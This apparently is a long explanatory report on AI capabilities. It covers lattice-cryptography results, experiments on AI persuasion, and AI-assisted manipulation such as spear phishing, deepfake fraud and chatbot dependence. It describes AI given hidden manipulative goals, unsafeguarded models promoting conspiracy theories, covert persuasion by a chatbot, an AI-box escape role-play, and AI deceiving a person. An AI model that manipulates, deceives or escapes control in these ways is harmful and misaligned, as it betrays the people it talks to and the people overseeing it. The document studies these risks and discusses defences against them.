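On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results in lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and this kind of encryption relies on particular points being hard to find when the grid has hundreds of dimensions. Governments are adopting it because a large quantum computer could break most older methods of agreeing on secret keys.

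The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one of the papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,024, a typical exponential algorithm might take 2^1,024 steps, and a typical quasi-polynomial one 2^100.

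Those numbers only illustrate the difference, and the attack does not apply to every lattice problem. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards built on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

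The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is less alarming for encryption than it sounds. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to n variables so that they meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, the hardest cases take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero. The new algorithms take fewer steps because their exponent grows more slowly than n.

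An attacker can rewrite the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT problem, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm could in principle help. But the rewriting adds many variables. If a 128-bit cipher becomes a problem with n = 10,000 variables, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would need about 2^750 steps, far more than the 2^128 needed to try every key. The hypothesis also concerned the hardest cases as n grows without limit, so it implies little about a cipher of fixed size.

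Encryption has survived similar algorithms before. Mathematicians have known for decades how to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, but RSA, which relies on factoring being hard, has stayed secure against ordinary computers because its users chose longer keys. The refutation removes support for many results that assumed the hypothesis, including some that cryptographers might have used to argue that a system was safe. P versus NP remains open. A practical, fast algorithm for every problem in NP would break nearly all the encryption in use, but the new algorithms are far from that.

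Unpublished findings may matter more. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that US officials urged a faster switch to new encryption in early December because of separate discoveries about methods now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are.

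Replacing encryption involves the same delays as fixing software, and old equipment again takes longest. An attacker can also copy encrypted data today and keep it until someone finds a way to read it, so changing a hospital's encryption in 2030 won't protect patient records that a thief copied in 2026.

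## Persuasion: how far AI can change what people believe

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. A doctor who shows a patient the results of a vaccine trial is persuading without manipulating. A salesman who invents a deadline to hurry a customer is both persuading and manipulating.

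Measuring changes in opinion cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025) singles out "non-transparent or unfair" influence, but it counts any large shift of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. An AI that moves people ten points with true claims gets the same score as one that does so with invented ones, so researchers also have to check what the AI told people. Most experiments study opinions on public questions rather than fraud or emotional dependence, in which an AI exploits a particular person.

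### Measuring a change of mind

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns them at random to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which might chat with an AI about something unrelated.
3. Everyone rates the statement again.
4. In some experiments, the researchers ask once more, weeks or months later.

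Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The people who talked to the persuader end at 55, and the control group ends at 43. The persuader's effect is the 12-point difference. Something else, such as thinking about the question a second time, must have caused the control group's 3-point rise, and it probably affected the other group equally.

A 12-point effect is an average, so everyone might have moved by 12 points, or a quarter of people by 48 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead report the share of people who support a policy, or divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions vary.

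### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paired online participants with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, for a text conversation about one of ten British policy questions. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the whole project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

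The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
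| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters beat random online workers by only 3.6 points, and AI beat the debaters by more than that. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

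AI meets the working definition on this task even when compared with experts. But the task is narrow, because the participants were strangers exchanging text. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators, or people the participants already trusted.

AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a spoken conversation, both sides would speak at perhaps 150 words a minute, so AI might lose much of its advantage.

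The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

AI also did better at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

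Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

### Adverts, elections and conspiracy theories

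Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared AI with campaign adverts in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which covers two experiments with 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Chatbots raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. However, the chatbots had more time, since they wrote a median of 614 words and the video lasted a minute at most.

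Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates and changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the results apply to an actual campaign.

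Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also increase it. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for or against it.

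Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. OpenAI's standard version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions. A second conversation then corrected the AI's false claims, and belief in the theories dropped below where it had started.

Older comparisons between AI and human persuaders disagreed about which was more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context.

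### What makes an AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the possible causes on 76,977 British participants, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The table gives the average gain from each change.

| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
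| Training open-weight models to persuade | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |

For the persuasion training, the researchers taught a second model, using about 56,000 earlier conversations, to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive AI, and the safeguards on closed models would not stop them.

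Larger models were generally more persuasive, but size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among the companies' own models, because each company trains its models differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an updated edition of the Shanghai report, also describes more capable models as more persuasive. Weaker models often strengthened the opinions they argued against.

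**Facts.** Most of the changes that made AI more persuasive also made it state more checkable facts. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The 2026 comparison with expert persuaders showed the same pattern, with the average number of claims per conversation accounting for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of humans and AIs. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 to 12.

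These are correlations, so they do not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Confident wording is another possible cause. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with paid online workers and linked the AI's advantage partly to emphatic language. But the AI that beat the debaters used fewer emphatic words than the debaters and the other human persuaders did.

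Chen, Kalla and Le's results fit less well with the explanation that models persuade by giving facts. Telling models to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0, and overall it produced no gain. Conversations that urged people to do something, such as sign a petition, were more persuasive, but those with more sources and numbers were not.

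**Personal data.** Many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to what it knows about each person. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who lacked them. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. The published article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew the second result in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The corrected difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

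Other findings on personal data are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than generic ones, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage. The gain of 0.4 points in the table comes from by far the largest of these samples, so the benefit of simple personal data is probably real but small. An AI that had read a year of someone's private conversations would know much more than six facts, and these experiments don't show how much the extra knowledge would help.

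### More persuasive and less accurate

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and get nearly 30% of its claims wrong, compared with 16% wrong on average.

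The false claims were probably a by-product of pressing models to supply more facts, since a model under that pressure likely runs out of accurate ones. When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on these experiments, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth.

People in the conversations with experts and AI were bad at noticing false claims, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). In the election experiments, AI that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims than AI that supported left-leaning ones, even when instructed to be truthful.

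When Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the amount it raised belief in conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The amount it lowered belief when arguing against them stayed at about 11 points. Developers can therefore use a simple instruction to make a model better at promoting true beliefs than false ones, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave the instruction out.

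### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

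Different versions of the AI were best at changing opinions and at winning petition signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI could therefore affect politics by getting supporters to act, even if it converted few opponents.

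### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Political campaigns have long found votes hard to change. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns had a minimal effect on whom people chose in American general elections. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool because they judge what they hear by what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker.

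The AI experiments only partly support Mercier. Participants failed to notice false claims, and AI could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. However, participants already thought these theories might be true, and they changed their minds again when they heard the corrections. Very large changes in belief were also more common toward the truth than away from it. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

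Getting people's attention is a more serious limit. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a voter receiving a message and accepting it. AI is good at getting voters to accept a message, but the researchers judged that campaigns could reach large numbers of voters much more easily by traditional methods.

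Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

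| | Effect in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The subject came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it. This rarity does not fully explain the result, since the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received the argument because of the experiment. A passing mention of the subject is also less persuasive than a whole conversation about it.

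Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The perceived bias could make it even less persuasive, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think an AI is politically biased.

Rival messages also limit persuasion. If two campaigns use equally good AI on the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out. It would not cancel if one side had a much better model, or if the company supplying both sides restricted what its model would argue for.

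Reading speed may set another limit. In the contest with the debaters, AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points when it made 12 claims instead of 37. On the researchers' graph, the effect grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so raising it 4.2 points above the 37-claim level would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual rate, that is nearly 6,000 words, or about 25 minutes of reading. A superintelligence could write them in seconds, but people would not read any faster. To do much better, it would have to choose better arguments, and no experiment shows how much more persuasive those could be.

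### Repetition, trust and a billion users

People who doubt that persuasion has a low ceiling can argue that one conversation is a poor guide to the effect of an AI that someone consults every day for years, because repetition could renew the effect before it fades. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If an AI moved someone by 10 points each month and 40% of the accumulated shift lasted until the next conversation, the total just after each conversation would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If 80% lasted, it would level off at 50.

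Nobody knows whether a tenth conversation with an AI persuades people as well as the first. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset in which people discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks, should help researchers find out. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that their stealth effect grew over eight weeks, but they tested brief mentions.

Trust could also build up over months. Velez and colleagues' participants trusted the chatbot slightly more after the first four weeks, and the stealth effect was larger among those who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021). That difference could easily be due to chance, and a few weeks with a research chatbot is a weak test of the effect of years with a personal assistant.

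The number of users also makes small effects matter. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than any canvassing operation could visit. But only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

The evidence so far suggests that AI has a fairly limited ability to change people's beliefs through hidden persuasion in ordinary use, and a greater ability to do so in open conversations that people agree to have. There is very little evidence about how far a trusted AI could change beliefs by arguing openly for years.

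### From an experiment to an election

Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches 20% of voters, and 3 in every 100 of them switch to its candidate. The candidate's vote share rises by 0.20 × 3, or 0.6 percentage points. Among 10 million voters, that is 60,000 votes. If all the switchers would otherwise have voted for the main rival, the gap between the two candidates changes by twice as much, 1.2 points or 120,000 votes.

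This estimate assumes that the effect lasts until election day and that the rival doesn't respond. If the conversations take place a month earlier and only 40% of the switches last, the gain falls to 0.24 points. If the rival's equally good chatbot also persuades half as many people, the net gain is 0.12 points, or 12,000 votes, which would decide only a very close election.

Reach matters as much as skill in this calculation. An AI twice as persuasive would double the gain, and so would the existing AI if it reached 40% of voters. The 3 points here are actual votes. A 3-point move on a 100-point opinion scale might change fewer votes, because a firm supporter can become a little less enthusiastic and still vote the same way.

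### Altman's forecast

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes".

The forecast has held up for text conversations between strangers, if "superhuman" means better than the best people tested. AI beat world-champion debaters in experiments that began in October 2025. More than a year later, it is still worse than good human researchers at open-ended projects, and probably worse than ordinary employees at learning a job over months. But AI also overtook the best mathematicians on some famous problems during 2026, so persuasion was not unusually early.

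No AI measured so far comes close to being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. The AI that beat the champions moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and about 85% of that shift had disappeared within a year.

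## Manipulation: deceiving and exploiting particular people

Unlike an election campaign, which has to win over thousands of voters, a thief may need to deceive only one payroll clerk. Persuasion experiments measure average changes in opinion, which hardly matter to someone looking for one person with the right password, signature or key. Such a manipulator can approach many people and exploit whoever doesn't refuse.

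Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 0.5% chance of falling for a deception. The chance that at least one of them does is:

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 0.993$$

If an attacker tries a trick on all 1,000 employees of a company, and it fools one person in 200, an average of five employees will fall for it, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%.

This result depends on the employees' chances being independent. Suppose the attacker sends everyone the same message, with a 10% chance of being convincing. If it is convincing, 5% of employees fall for it, and otherwise nobody does. Each employee's risk is still 0.5%, but the company's risk is only about 10%. The attacker can raise the company's risk again by writing a different message for each person, which used to be too much work but is easy with AI.

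The result also assumes that nobody reports the attack. Suppose the attacker approaches employees one at a time, and each has a 0.5% chance of falling for the trick and a 2% chance of reporting it, which ends the attack. A report is always four times as likely as a success, so the attacker's chance of winning is at most 20%, however many employees there are. Writing to all 1,000 in the same minute avoids this problem, unless the security team can respond before the first victim falls for the trick.

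Having many potential targets doesn't help an attacker who needs access that only one particular person can give. Yudkowsky tried to show in 2002 that even a forewarned person could be vulnerable. In two "AI box" role-plays, he played a confined AI and persuaded the person playing its guard to let it out. These role-plays are weak evidence because he never published the conversations, the guards were volunteers and little was at stake.

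### The means

Social engineering, or tricking a person into giving access, information or money, is much older than computers. A manipulator can also use bribes and threats, which don't require deception.

| Means | Why it works | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | People often obey a boss, a bank or the police without checking | One operator can play many roles in many languages |
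| Tailored messages | Familiar details make a request seem routine | Researching each target costs pennies |
| Cloned voices and video | People trust voices and faces they know | A recording of someone is enough to imitate them |
| Long relationships | Trust or affection builds up over weeks | One system can keep thousands of relationships going |
| Bribery and threats | Money or fear outweighs loyalty | An AI can bargain with many people, but it still needs money or something to threaten them with |

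Long relationships are the most expensive of these for human criminals. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other online crime, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The fraudsters befriend strangers, show them fake profits, and charge them "taxes" when they try to withdraw their money. The gangs are mostly in Southeast Asia and force trafficking victims to do the work. Copies of an AI could replace these workers and run around the clock.

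Criminals can get a company's data by bribing its staff, even when its software is secure. In 2025 criminals paid overseas support staff of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customers' data. Threats are also common. That year the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate pictures.

### AI-written phishing

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone trustworthy in a message so that the recipient will click a link or give away a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the recipient.

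For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent one email each to 101 people, mostly from universities, who expected targeted marketing. An AI tool searched the web for information about each of its targets, then wrote a profile and an email. 54% of the people who received its emails clicked the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. When a person helped the AI, the rate rose only to 56%.

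The tie with the experts is uncertain because each group had about 25 people, so the true rate for either could easily have been anywhere from 35% to 75%. The experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote one for each person. The experiment was published in a journal in 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues), but it tested AI from 2024.

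In a much larger field experiment, a human expert did clearly better than the AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. This time the expert spent seven minutes tailoring each email, using the same kind of public information as the AI. The last column of the table applies the 1,000-employee calculation to the measured rates.

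| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked | Emails needed for a 99% chance of at least one click |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | 116 |
| Tailored by AI | 10.0% | 44 |
| Tailored by a human expert | 24.2% | 17 |

The expert would need about two hours to write 17 emails. The AI took about 45 seconds per email on one graphics chip and cost roughly $0.03 each time, so it could write 44 in 33 minutes for $1.32. The AI was far more effective per dollar, even though its individual emails were less effective than the expert's. After clicking, the victim may still have to type in a password or open a file for the attack to succeed.

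These figures probably understate what AI can do now. Czybik and colleagues used small open-weight models that run on a single chip, and the university had warned its staff to expect an exercise. Oddly, the people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles into vague emails, whereas with short profiles they used the few facts available. A stronger model would be less likely to turn a detailed profile into a vague email.

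In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their jobs, at four levels of detail. The odds that someone said they would open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious, as did requests that didn't suit the channel.

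In the same survey, people who would not have clicked were less likely to report the more personal messages and more likely to just delete them. Deleting a message keeps that employee safe but doesn't warn the next colleague. In the earlier example, if the chance of a report fell from 2% to 0.5%, the attacker's chance of success would rise from 20% to 50%. The participants knew that the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so their behaviour at work might differ.

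### Deepfakes and the cost of fraud

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to criminals after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, realistic imitations made with AI. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier email, but the call removed those doubts. In 2019 criminals had already used a clone of a chief executive's voice to take about $240,000 from a British energy company.

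Official figures suggest that AI-assisted fraud is still a small part of all fraud. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion people reported losing to internet crime. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams and just over $30 million from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment. Business email compromise cost $3 billion in all, so victims linked only about 1% of that amount to AI.

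The FBI warns that the AI figures may be too low. A victim can report a strange voice on the phone, but cannot tell that software wrote a fluent email. But a criminal who used AI might have succeeded without it, so even a perfect count would not show how much fraud AI has caused.

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2026). Reported losses to all fraud rose by about 25% in a year, to $16 billion. Some of these losses are also in the FBI's total, because victims can report to both agencies.

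In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance (2026) reported that losses to criminals posing as banks, the police or other organisations fell by 12% in 2025, while losses to romance fraud rose by 23% and to investment fraud by 40%. If AI impersonation were already overwhelming people's defences, losses to this kind of impersonation should have risen. The frauds that grew usually depend on winning someone's trust over time, and a bank's warning about a suspicious payment is less likely to stop a customer who believes they are helping a partner. Annual figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027.

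### Testing an AI that has a hidden goal

Google DeepMind has run the largest experiments on manipulation by an AI company. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. The 10,101 participants were in Britain, the United States and India. They fell into three groups:

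- One group talked to an AI with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.
- Another talked to an AI that had the same goal, but with instructions not to deceive anyone.
- The control group read cards that argued for the same conclusion.

In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary sum of about $1,000 in their own currency between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a small bonus on their choice. Both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to stake money. The AI also beat the cards on most measures in public policy. It did worst on supplements. People found it repetitive there, and the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening a view.

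The AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies about policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not. But the AI instructed to manipulate was often no better at changing what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes, and disparaging other people with larger ones, though the tactics may not have caused these differences.

This agrees with the finding from political persuasion that invented evidence adds little. But it may not hold for fraud, which depends mostly on lying about who is speaking. An email asking for $25 million would fail if the sender admitted to being a stranger. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship, romance, voice or highly personal targeting, and they had no human manipulators for comparison. Their results therefore cannot show whether AI meets the working definition of superintelligence at manipulation.

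AI has also deceived someone outside experiments like this, in the AISI incident described earlier.

### Dependence on chatbots

A chatbot can exploit a person's weaknesses even if neither the system nor its developer intends it. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and users tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. The same training can teach a model to agree with a user who believes their neighbours are spying on them.

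In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If those shares still hold, they are 1.8 million and 840,000 of today's 1.2 billion weekly users. Many of these people would have been ill or isolated anyway, so the numbers do not measure harm from the chatbot.

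Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more US states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

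A manipulator could use the same attachment. If 0.15% of a million government employees were strongly attached to one chatbot, whoever controlled it would have the trust of 1,500 of them. That trust would give a manipulator a better start than any phishing email, but no published experiment shows what a manipulator could do with it.

### Many personas that seem to agree

A manipulator can also influence a person through the people around them, or through fake accounts that look like real people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of AI agents that have lasting identities, vary what they write, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision.

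They argue that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. This is often sensible. Suppose ten strangers comment on a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right. If all ten agree, a reader who started out undecided should be about 98% confident that they're right. But if one operator wrote all ten comments, they count as one opinion at most, and the reader should be at most 60% confident.

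Faked agreement could be most effective on a small scale. A town councillor who normally gets three letters about a planning application might mistake 60 invented ones for widespread local opposition. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to harass particular politicians, journalists or academics until they withdraw from public life. The target may give up before anyone works out that the abuse is artificial.

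Most of this is a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk in Africa, finds that the components already exist but nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. It distinguishes these swarms from simple networks of automated accounts and from fake personas that people still direct. Earlier campaigns also give limited reason to expect manipulation to succeed. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

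Platforms look for fake accounts by checking whether several accounts act too similarly to be independent. That catches accounts that copy and paste, but AI agents that post at different times in different styles are harder to find. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person would be a stronger defence, but users would lose some privacy.

### Defences that do not rely on spotting the lie

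Relying on employees to recognise fakes makes little sense if fakes keep improving, so the better defences work even when the victim is completely fooled.

The simplest defence is to check a request through a second channel that the attacker did not choose, such as by ringing the boss on a number already on file. The Arup employee's second check was only a kind of check, because the criminals had set up the call. In July 2024 a caller using the voice of Ferrari's chief executive hung up when a Ferrari executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days before.

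Requiring two people to approve a payment is also very effective. If only 20 of the company's 1,000 employees can make payments, and each still has a 0.5% chance of falling for the trick, the chance that at least one does is 9.5%. If every payment needs two of them, the trick has to fool at least two people, and the chance of that is below 0.5%. The second approver has to check independently, because someone who signs only because a colleague has already signed adds no protection.

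Software can catch some of the messages. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails without wrongly flagging any genuine ones. But they tested it on only 18 genuine emails, so a filter that wrongly blocked one in seven could have passed by luck. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged only one. They noted that defenders could have blocked the campaign after noticing that it reused the same sender names. They put more trust in limiting the damage by giving each account as little access as possible and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

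A manipulator that can also hack could get around some of these checks, for example by taking over the boss's phone number or reading the company's payment rules before choosing a target. Identity checks also don't stop an employee who has taken a bribe and knows who is asking, or a customer who willingly sends money to someone they love.

Growing distrust also protects people, because a clerk who has heard of cloned voices is more likely to call back to check. But it slows honest work, and people may start to ignore genuine warnings. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some manipulators would welcome this, and that anyone can dismiss a real critic as a bot.

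### How AI companies treat the risk

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion, alongside hacking, as one of four dangerous abilities in its Preparedness Framework, but removed persuasion in April 2025. To be covered by the new version, an ability must meet several conditions, including that it could cause severe harm that is sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

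Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework it uses for severe risks. In the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards and a formal review before release. The company calls the threshold "exploratory" and gives no figure for how large a change counts as substantial.

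The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because manipulation does harm more slowly than some other dangers and society can defend itself. That is reasonable for political influence, which takes many conversations and which opponents can answer, but it applies much less well to the deception of one well-placed person. Correcting the deception a week later could not undo the Arup payments, and an employee who gave away the weights of a powerful model could not take them back.

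## Economic activity: earning money and replacing human work

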